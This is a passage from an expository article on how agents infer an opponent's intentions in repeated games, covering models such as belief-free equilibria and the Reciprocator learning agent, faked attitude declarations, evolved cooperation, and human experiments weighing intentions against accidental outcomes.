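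More accurate signals do not solve the problem. Jehiel and Samuelson cite a result by the economist Hitoshi Matsushima that applies when the players' signals are independent, the players do not randomise, and each player acts the same way whenever it has the same beliefs about what the other has seen and done. In every equilibrium, the players then play an equilibrium of the single-round game in each round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means they always defect. Alice removes Bob's incentive to cooperate by reasoning correctly from her belief that he is cooperative.

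Economists have found several ways around this result. One is to assume that the signals are almost public, so that a player who gets a bad signal can expect the other to know about it. Another is to assume that players are unsure of their opponent's strategy. If there is a 10% chance that Bob always defects, one bad signal raises that chance to 0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 68%, and Alice has good reason to respond.

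A third solution, the belief-free equilibrium, makes beliefs irrelevant because each player randomises so that the other earns the same in the long run whether it cooperates or defects. In the donation game, for example, giving costs 1 point and brings the other player 3. Suppose each player misreads the other's move 10% of the time, and the agent always gives after seeing a gift but gives with probability 7/12 after seeing a refusal. If the opponent gives, the chance that the agent sees a gift rises from 10% to 90%, which raises the chance of a gift in return by 0.8 × 5/12, or one third. Since a gift brings 3 points, the expected gain is 1 point, equal to the cost of giving.

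If both players follow this rule, each gives about 94% of the time, and neither has to form an opinion about the other. The rule's weakness is that a player who earns the same from giving and refusing has no positive reason to mix them in the right proportions.

Jehiel and Samuelson's own solution relies on players misjudging their opponents in a way that encourages cooperation. Their players learn what to expect from a record of earlier games between other people, which lists the moves but not the private signals. Alice sorts the situations in the record into those where nobody had yet defected and those where somebody had. In one small example, players cooperated in five eighths of their moves in the first group and in a quarter of those in the second. Alice assumes Bob follows these frequencies, so she expects that defecting would make him much less likely to cooperate. Bob cannot see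 her move directly, so her model of him is wrong, but it gives her a reason to cooperate that a correct model might not.

### Rewarding influence

The Reciprocator of Zhou and colleagues applies incentives to an opponent that is still learning. The bonus described earlier, for returning help or harm, leads the agent to change which actions the opponent finds rewarding, without estimating why the opponent acted. The agent calculates it in three steps:

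influence of an action = other player's expected reward after the action − average expected reward over the actor's usual actions

new balance = old balance + opponent's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the opponent

bonus = old balance × agent's influence on the opponent

Suppose two players take turns in the donation game, and each usually gives half the time. The opponent gives first, which leaves the agent 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points better off than usual, so the balance is 1.5. If the agent gives in return, its influence is also 1.5 and its bonus is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, more than the 1 point it gives up. If it refuses, its influence is −1.5 and it loses 2.25.

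Zhou and colleagues tested the agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection pays −2. They compared it with two methods that try to steer an opponent's learning. LOLA calculates how its own behaviour will change the opponent's next learning step, which requires knowing or modelling how the opponent learns. MFOS practises over many complete learning runs against opponents that restart each time. The table shows what happened when each agent met an ordinary learner that pursued only its own reward:

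| Partner of the ordinary learner | Partner's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |

When playing a Reciprocator, a selfish learner became almost fully cooperative, and both players benefited. MFOS earned more than the Reciprocator did, but only by exploiting the learner. When MFOS played the Reciprocator, its advantage was much smaller, with MFOS earning −0.98 and the Reciprocator −1.06. In Coins, two Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 turns, compared with about 2 previously reported for a version of LOLA that has to model its opponent.

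Because the agent gives little credit for steady kindness, an opponent could exploit it by behaving badly for a while to get more credit for behaving well later. A gift counts for only 0.3 points if the opponent usually gives 90% of the time, but for 2.7 if it usually gives 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues make this harder to exploit by estimating the opponent's usual behaviour from many earlier games, so that the estimate changes slowly. They also had to choose the weight of the bonus by hand, and the agent maximises its reward within one game at a time, so it may balance present rewards and future influence poorly. The switching agent that Morri and colleagues published in 2026 also relies on incentives, but it needs no such bonus.

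### Responses that evolve

Cooperation can also arise without the players calculating anything. In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morozov and Feigel (2026) studied evolving populations in which each individual's willingness to cooperate depends on who the opponent is. They found that high levels of cooperation can evolve without family ties, spatial structure or explicit reciprocal arrangements, as long as individuals recognise their opponents consistently over several encounters. Rutgers, Morozov's university, reports that the simulations included populations of neural networks playing repeated games.

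In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), Morozov described a model in which two cooperators get 10 points each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 20 while its partner loses 10. In the standard version, each individual has the same probability of cooperating with everyone, and the population collapses into defection within about 500 generations. In the new version, an individual can cooperate with one group and defect against another.

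A small calculation shows why recognition helps. Suppose that a tenth of a population cooperates with its own group and defects against everyone else, while the rest always defect. If individuals meet at random, group members average 0.1 × 10 = 1 point per encounter and the others average 0, so the group grows. Members don't need to infer each other's intent. But a defector that could pass as a member would average 0.1 × 20 = 2 points and spread faster than the real members.

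Morozov leaves this kind of deception to future research. He identifies another danger in a group that everyone else likes but whose members do not like one another. Such a group spreads quickly because others cooperate with it, and the society collapses once the group dominates. New mutants eventually replace even successful cooperative groups after a chaotic transition.

Cooperation can also fail to evolve. A figure in AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a press release about the study, shows two simulated populations over 2,000 generations. One reached almost complete cooperation and the other became selfish. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), which studies players who respond to earlier moves, finds that cooperation declines sharply at very high mutation rates.

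These results explain how cooperation can begin among organisms that cannot reason about motives, but they are less useful to a single agent choosing how to treat one opponent. Harmful responses disappear from an evolving population because the individuals that have them leave fewer descendants, while an agent in a single relationship suffers the harm from its own mistakes.

### Faked attitudes

If an agent is known to reward kindness, a selfish opponent has a reason to fake kindness, and the easiest way is to lie. Damer and Gini considered letting players declare their attitudes before choosing their actions, since players cooperate better when each knows the other's attitude. They simulated false declarations in the same kind of random games as before. On average, an indifferent player always gained by claiming a positive attitude, and its opponent lost by believing the claim. Damer reports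 that the most profitable claim was an attitude of 1.

The following game shows how such a lie works. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the other player gets 0. As in the earlier game, an agent with an attitude of one half cooperates only if it expects cooperation. If an indifferent opponent admits its attitude, the agent expects it to defect, and both get 3. If the opponent claims an attitude of 1, the agent expects it to cooperate and therefore cooperates. The opponent then defects and gets 8, while the agent gets 0.

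In Damer's simulations, believing such a claim nearly always lowered an agent's payoff, unless the agent had a negative attitude. In that case, an indifferent opponent could sometimes do better by pretending to be hostile too, and the false claim stopped the agent from giving up its own payoff to hurt the opponent.

An agent can protect itself from false declarations by ignoring them and judging the opponent's actions, but Damer warns that an opponent can also choose actions that look generous and barely reduce its own payoff. Suppose only the opponent's action affects the payoffs. It can take 0.80 for itself and leave the agent 0.20, or take 0.79 and leave the agent 0.90. If it chooses the second option, it gives up 0.01, so the agent can infer only that the opponent's attitude is above about 0.014.

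In Damer's particle filter, the starting attitudes above 0.014 average about 0.8, so the reciprocating agent would adopt an attitude of about 0.9 after one gift that required little sacrifice from the opponent. If the opponent later refused to give up 0.4 so that the agent could gain 0.8, the agent's estimate of the opponent's attitude would fall to about 0.25. The opponent may already have benefited from the agent's generosity by then.

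Help that requires little sacrifice affects the other approaches differently. Under approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the opponent gets no credit for such help because the cooperative policy would have chosen the same action, and its debit still grows each time it refuses to make a larger sacrifice to help. A Reciprocator, by contrast, credits the opponent with the whole benefit of a gift, however little the opponent gave up. An agent that judges the opponent by its own payoffs may also overestimate how cooperative the opponent is, but it has at least received a real benefit.

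The firms in Green and Porter's model respond only to the price, so a firm cannot change how the others respond by making false promises about its intentions.

### When the incentives change

A selfish opponent is as useful as a kind one only while helping the agent also benefits the opponent. Suppose a selfish opponent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round, and the agent uses Nash reversion. If the opponent defects, it loses 2 points in every later round, for a discounted total of 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18 points, so it does not defect for the usual gain of 2 points. But if it could once gain 20 extra points by making the agent lose 60, it would do so, because 20 exceeds 18. An opponent with an attitude of one half would refuse even if the agent could never retaliate, because it would value the agent's loss at 30 points.

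The same problem arises when the end of a relationship is known. Suppose that in the last encounter the agent can either do nothing or let the opponent choose between gaining 10 points while the agent loses 20, and gaining 5 while the agent gains 10. A selfish opponent chooses the first outcome, while one with an attitude above one sixth chooses the second. Offering the choice is worthwhile only if the agent is more than two thirds sure that the opponent is kind.

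The opponent's earlier cooperation may not be evidence of cooperative intent. If the incentives were strong enough to make every type of opponent cooperate, the likelihood ratio for each cooperative move was 1, and the agent's beliefs about the opponent's type should be the same after a hundred rounds as before the first. An agent that rewards cooperation therefore makes the opponent's type harder to learn.

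Selfish players may have a reason to cooperate even when everyone knows which round is last. *Cooperation without Reputation* describes a leading explanation, due to David Kreps and colleagues, in which players are unsure of one another's payoffs. If a player thinks there is even a small chance that the opponent is a genuine cooperator, a selfish opponent can gain by keeping up that impression for a while. The rival explanation is that some players really are altruistic. Both predict cooperation in the early rounds, and they differ most clearly in the last one, when a selfish player no longer has a reputation to protect.

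Incentives can also fail from the start if the opponent is hostile. With an attitude of −1, an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. That difference is zero under both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the threat of mutual defection takes away nothing the opponent values. Defecting first gives it a lead of 5 points. An agent that relies on the threat therefore assumes that the opponent cares enough about its own payoff.

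To learn more, the agent has to observe the opponent in situations where helping lowers the opponent's own payoff and brings no later reward. It could offer small opportunities of this kind before taking a large risk. But a selfish opponent that recognised the test would pass it, so the evidence is reliable only if the opponent believes its choice will not affect how the agent treats it later.

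## How people weigh intentions against outcomes

If an agent knows what its opponent chose and the likely effects of that choice, the actual result is no further evidence of intent. Yet people don't always ignore the result, and legal penalties can depend on it. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) compares two men who shoot at a rival. One tries to kill the rival but misses, and in Massachusetts he can expect five to ten years in prison for attempted murder. The other only wants to frighten the rival but kills him by accident, and he faces a mandatory life sentence.

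In most experimental games, players get the result they choose, so a response to the choice looks the same as a response to the result. To separate the two, experimenters let chance alter the result, then tell the other player both the choice and the result.

### A dice game played once

Cushman and colleagues used a game like the earlier dice example, but with three dice. One player, the roller, divided $10 with a partner by choosing a die and rolling it. The selfish die gave the roller all $10 on four of its six faces, an even split on one, and nothing on the last. The fair die was most likely to give an even split, and the generous die was most likely to give the partner everything. Any die could produce any of the three results, so a roller could choose the fair die and still end up with all the money.

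The partner could then add up to $9 to the roller's payoff or take up to $9 away, at no personal cost. Both players knew that the experimenters would carry out this response in only one game in ten. Rollers therefore risked little by choosing the selfish die, which gave partners a reason to see a fair or generous choice as sincere. Partners decided in advance how to respond to each of the nine combinations of die and result.

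Of the 30 partners, 11 responded only to the result, 14 responded to both the result and the choice of die, and none responded only to the choice of die. The other five gave $9 in every case. On average, partners' responses were $4.29 lower after a selfish result than after an even split, but only $1.47 lower when the roller had chosen the selfish die instead of the fair one. Choosing the generous die instead of the fair one made no significant difference.

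These figures exaggerate the gap, because the partner had more at stake in the result than in the choice of die. If the fair die gave an even split on four faces and each of the other results on one, choosing the selfish die lowered the partner's expected share from $5 to $2.50, while a selfish result lowered the actual share from $5 to nothing. The response fell by 59 cents per dollar of expected loss and by 86 cents per dollar of actual loss, so the result still counted for more, but not three times as much.

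Partners responded to results partly for reasons other than blame. Another 30 pairs played with a single die that made all three results equally likely, so the roller had no choice to make. Partners' responses were still $2.17 lower after a selfish result than after an even split, presumably because they wanted to even out the payoffs. In the main game, the difference was $2.12 larger. This extra amount looks like blame, since it appeared only when the roller had some control over the result. Partners gave no such extra reward for generous results.

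### Wages set by choice and chance

Intentions mattered more in Charness and Levine's *The Road to Hell* (2004), where 244 students acted as firms and workers. Each firm had $12 and paid its worker either $4 or $8. A coin flip then raised or lowered the worker's pay by $2. A worker who ended up with $6 had either a generous firm and bad luck or a stingy firm and good luck. Workers could give up $1 to raise or lower the firm's earnings by $4, or do nothing.

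In this version, a firm that paid the high wage kept less money, so workers might have rewarded it because it was poorer. Charness and Levine ran a second version to rule this out. The firm started with $14, and the coin flip moved $2 between the firm and the worker, so both ways the worker could earn $6 left the firm with $8.

| Version | Wage | Worker's luck | Firm has | Worker has | Workers who punished | Workers who rewarded |
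|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck affects worker only | Low | Bad | $8 | $2 | 25% | 8% |
| Luck affects worker only | Low | Good | $8 | $6 | 19% | 10% |
| Luck affects worker only | High | Bad | $4 | $6 | 3% | 39% |
| Luck affects worker only | High | Good | $4 | $10 | 0% | 60% |
| Luck moves money between them | Low | Bad | $12 | $2 | 42% | 2% |
| Luck moves money between them | Low | Good | $8 | $6 | 40% | 2% |
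| Luck moves money between them | High | Bad | $8 | $6 | 9% | 14% |
| Luck moves money between them | High | Good | $4 | $10 | 5% | 58% |

Charness and Levine's 2007 paper *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes* concluded that workers in its experiments responded strongly to intentions and more modestly to outcomes. In the second version, workers with $6 punished the firm 40% of the time after a low wage and 9% of the time after a high one. The payoffs were identical in both situations, so only the firm's choice can explain the difference.

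Luck had little effect on punishment but did affect rewards. When luck moved money between the players, workers rewarded a high wage 58% of the time after good luck and 14% after bad luck. Those percentages come from only 19 and 22 decisions, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Firms earned less by paying the high wage, even though some workers rewarded it. In the first version, they earned an average of $7.47 after paying the low wage and $5.91 after the high one. A high wage was therefore fairly good evidence of goodwill, unless the firm had overestimated how often workers would reward it.

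### A repeated game with visible intentions

Players in these experiments could not build a relationship with one partner. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the computer reversed each player's chosen move with probability 1/8. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3 points in one version and 8 in the other.

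In the main condition, 84 people saw both the move their partner had chosen and the move that took effect. Other groups saw only the second of these, or played without errors. The study included 338 people in all. In the last four games of each session, they cooperated at these rates:

| Benefit to partner | Errors, intentions visible | Errors, intentions hidden | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 60% | 32% | 49% |
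| 8 points | 75% | 59% | 78% |

Seeing intentions brought cooperation back to about the level of a game without errors. A simple calculation shows why it could make such a difference. Suppose a player's partner uses tit-for-tat. Choosing to cooperate instead of defecting raises the chance of actually cooperating from 1/8 to 7/8, so it costs an average of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points. If the partner copies the player's intention, the expected return is

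chance of another round × effect of the partner's choice on its actual move × benefit = 7/8 × 0.75 × benefit.

If the partner copies only the move that took effect, the return is multiplied by a further 0.75, because an error may have reversed the player's choice.

| Benefit to partner | Average cost of choosing to cooperate | Return if partner copies the intention | Return if partner copies the actual move |
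|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.50 | 1.97 | 1.48 |
| 8 points | 1.50 | 5.25 | 3.94 |

With a benefit of 3 points, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner responds to intentions. Rand and colleagues note that when intentions are hidden at this benefit level, the only equilibrium is for both players to always defect. With a benefit of 8 points, cooperation is possible whether or not intentions are hidden.

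The researchers estimated how many people followed each of 17 strategies. When the benefit was 3, 77% of players followed strategies that ignore outcomes, and when it was 8, 69% did. These figures include people who always cooperated or always defected, and so ignored their partner's intentions too. About 55% and 52%, respectively, followed strategies that respond to intentions alone. When an accident made the partner's actual move differ from the intended one, people's next choice matched the intended move 82% of the time.

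Players who also used outcomes did so differently in the two versions. With a benefit of 8 points, about 19% of players followed a tolerant strategy, forgiving an attempted defection if an accident turned it into cooperation. With a benefit of 3 points, about 15% followed a punitive strategy, counting an accidental defection against a partner who had meant to cooperate.

The evidence for punitive players is stronger. With the lower benefit, people were significantly less likely to cooperate after the other player tried to cooperate but defected by accident than after the other player cooperated as intended. With the higher benefit, they cooperated 36% of the time after the other player tried to defect but accidentally helped them, and 28% of the time after the other player defected as intended. This difference could easily be due to chance.

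Rand and colleagues suggest that tolerant players want to signal that they are willing to cooperate, which makes sense when there is a lot to gain. Punitive players may dislike earning less than their partner. They may also worry that their partner will defect next, expecting them to misinterpret the accident. The data could not distinguish these motives.

When intentions were hidden, people seem to have tried to infer them. Only 43% of cooperative players looked back no further than the previous round, compared with at least 74% when intentions were visible. With the higher benefit, 81% of cooperative players let at least one defection pass before retaliating, compared with 59% when intentions were visible. They used a longer record to tell accidents from deliberate defections, as the noise filters of Au and Nau and of Hutter do.

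### Why the results differ

Ignoring accidents earns more in a repeated game because punishing one can end a useful relationship. With a benefit of 8 points, two players who intend to cooperate earn an average of 5.25 points each per round, while two who intend to defect earn 0.75, so each player loses 4.5 points a round if cooperation breaks down. With a benefit of 3 points, each loses only 0.75, which may be why punitive players appeared in that version. In the dice game, partners had no future cooperation to lose.

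Accidents also tend to even out in a long relationship, since each player sometimes gains from the other's errors. In a single game, no later roll can offset an accident. If a roller chooses the fair die but gets a selfish result, the roller gains the $5 that the partner loses, and only the partner's response can correct this.

The wage experiments suggest that people care who gains from bad luck. After a high wage and bad luck, workers rewarded the firm 39% of the time if the bad luck affected only them, but 14% of the time if the firm received the money they had lost. The comparison isn't perfect, because the first version used students taking part for course credit and the second used paid volunteers. The firm also had more money in the second version, so workers may have thought it needed their help less.

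The experiments also differed in how clearly they separated the choice from the accident. In the repeated game, the computer could change the player's choice. In the dice game, the roller chose a gamble and got one of its possible results. Rand and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by asking 96 people online to judge a bad result that followed a cooperative choice. Some read that the computer might change a player's choice, and others read that the player chose between two lotteries with the same odds. Those who read the lottery version rated the bad result as more intentional, at 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.27 for the other group.

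No experiment changed only whether the players would meet again, so the effect of repetition remains uncertain. Workers in the wage experiments had to pay to punish, while punishment in the dice game was free. Partners in the dice game also planned responses to all nine cases, which may have drawn their attention to the results, whereas workers responded to a single case after it happened. But the wage experiments show that people can respond strongly to intentions without any prospect of meeting again.

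### Sequential and simultaneous play

Outside the laboratory, players rarely see each other's intentions directly, but they may be able to infer them from the order of moves. McCabe, Smith and LePore (2000) argued that players can detect intentions in sequential play that they can't detect in simultaneous play, even when the payoffs are the same.

Suppose Alice can end a game with 4 points for each player, or pass. If she passes, Bob chooses between 6 points each and an outcome that gives him 9 and her 2. In the sequential version, Bob sees Alice pass before he chooses, so he knows she has given up a guaranteed 4 points and let her payoff depend on him. In the simultaneous version, each writes down a choice without seeing the other's, and Bob's choice takes effect only if Alice has passed.

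If Bob has a fixed attitude A towards Alice, he should choose the same way in both versions. Sharing equally is worth 6 + 6A to him, and taking the larger amount is worth 9 + 2A, so he shares if A is above three quarters. But if his attitude depends on how Alice has treated him, seeing her pass may raise A above three quarters. In the simultaneous version, he could imagine that she has passed, but he has no evidence of it.

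In *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003) divide theories of trust games into outcome-based and intention-based models. An outcome-based model ignores the intentions that players attribute to one another, so it predicts that Bob will choose the same way in both versions. An intention-based model allows him to be kinder after seeing Alice pass.

Alice's move is ambiguous even in the sequential version. If she is selfish and thinks Bob will share with probability q, her expected payoff from passing is 6q + 2(1 − q), so she passes if q is above one half. When she passes, Bob can infer that she either trusted him or cared about him, but he can't tell which. If the rules had forced her to pass, he could infer neither, as with the forced cooperation in Rabin's example.

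An agent that wants to show good intentions can therefore benefit from moving first, if the opponent sees the move and knows what the agent gave up. In Damer's random games, the players choose simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other's intentions until the next game.

### Why people blame others for accidents

One explanation for blaming people for accidental results is that the blamer has made an error. Partners in the dice game may not have understood the odds, or may not have thought about intentions. If so, the effect should be weaker among people who understand the game and should fade with practice.

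Neither prediction fits the results well. When Cushman and colleagues asked partners to guess which die the roller would choose, 28 of the 30 explained their guess by the die's most likely result. The 14 partners who took the choice of die into account still reacted strongly to the result, lowering their response by $4.18 after a selfish result. In the repeated game, the estimated share of players using both intentions and outcomes rose from 9% in the first four games to 19% in the last four when the benefit was lower, and from 4% to 19% when it was higher.

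Error may still explain some individual cases. *A hierarchy of mindreading strategies in joint action participation* (Landes, Howe and Kashima, 2021) reports four studies with 962 participants, who differed in how they inferred a partner's intentions. Some did not use the available information, some took the partner's signals at face value, and others also considered the partner's reliability or the payoffs. Some of the 11 partners in the dice game who responded only to results may not have thought about the roller's intentions.

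Blaming people for results could also be a rule of thumb that works well when intentions are hidden. With the error rate of 1/8 in Rand and colleagues' game, a defection is seven times as likely if the partner intended to defect as if they intended to cooperate. Someone used to relying on such evidence might keep doing so after intentions become visible. If so, people should react to good results as well as bad ones, and gradually stop as they get used to seeing intentions.

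The dice game fits this prediction only in part, because control over the result increased the response to selfish results but not to generous ones. In the repeated game, players relied more on outcomes over time, which also goes against the prediction, although they had little incentive to change. With the higher benefit, the tolerant strategy would have earned 37.5 points a game, compared with 37.7 for the best strategy that used only intentions. With the lower benefit, the punitive strategy would have earned 5.2, compared with 5.5 for the best alternatives.

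Rand and colleagues suggest that people may instead be following a rule of thumb when they respond to intentions in games played only once. A selfish player in such a game has no reason to reward or punish anyone, but responding to intentions is useful in the repeated relationships of ordinary life.

A third explanation is that blame teaches people to take care. Someone who expects punishment for causing harm, even by accident, has a reason to avoid risky actions. This predicts more blame when people have some control over the result, which is what Cushman and colleagues found. It can also explain why they found extra blame for selfish results but no extra reward for generous ones, if preventing harm matters more than encouraging accidental generosity.

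The responses in the dice game would have been strong enough to discourage selfishness if the experimenters had always carried them out. Under the same assumption about the fair die as before, choosing the selfish die raises the roller's expected share by $2.50. It also raises the probability of a selfish result by one half, so the response to results costs the roller about $2.15 on average. The response to the choice of die costs another $1.47, and the two together outweigh the gain, though neither would alone. With a one-in-ten chance of the experimenters carrying them out, the expected penalty was about 36 cents, and 17 of the 30 rollers chose the selfish die.

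But if the partner can see which die the roller chose, punishing the result is an inefficient way to teach. A dollar of punishment for choosing the selfish die makes that choice a dollar less attractive, while a dollar of punishment for a selfish result makes it only 50 cents less attractive and sometimes falls on rollers who chose the fair die. Punishing results makes more sense when nobody can see the choice, as in Green and Porter's cartel. The teaching explanation therefore works best if people learned to punish results in such situations and still do so when they can see intentions.

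It also predicts that people will ignore accidents that care could not have prevented. In the repeated game, the computer caused errors at a fixed rate, so players could not prevent them, and most players ignored them. The punitive minority did not, so their behaviour needs another explanation, such as a dislike of earning less than their partner.

If punishment is meant to teach, people should use different evidence when deciding whether to punish a partner than when deciding whether to keep one. *To Punish or to Leave* proposes testing this in a dice game with one selfish die and one fair die. After each roll, some participants can add to or take from the roller's payoff, while others decide whether to play the next round with the same roller or a new one. The hypothesis is that punishment will depend on both intentions and outcomes, but partner choice will depend only on intentions, because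 they better predict what the roller will do next.

Evidence from infants is consistent with the second half of this hypothesis. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* describes an experiment in which eight-month-olds saw some puppets try to help another puppet and fail, and others try to hinder it but accidentally help. The infants preferred the puppets that had tried to help. Children that young have little experience teaching others to be careful, but they may already benefit from choosing well-meaning companions.

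An agent playing with people should therefore be cautious about what it infers from punishment. A person who retaliates after an accident may know that the agent meant well and still want to even out the payoffs or discourage carelessness. Whether that person chooses to keep playing with the agent may be better evidence of what they think of its intentions.
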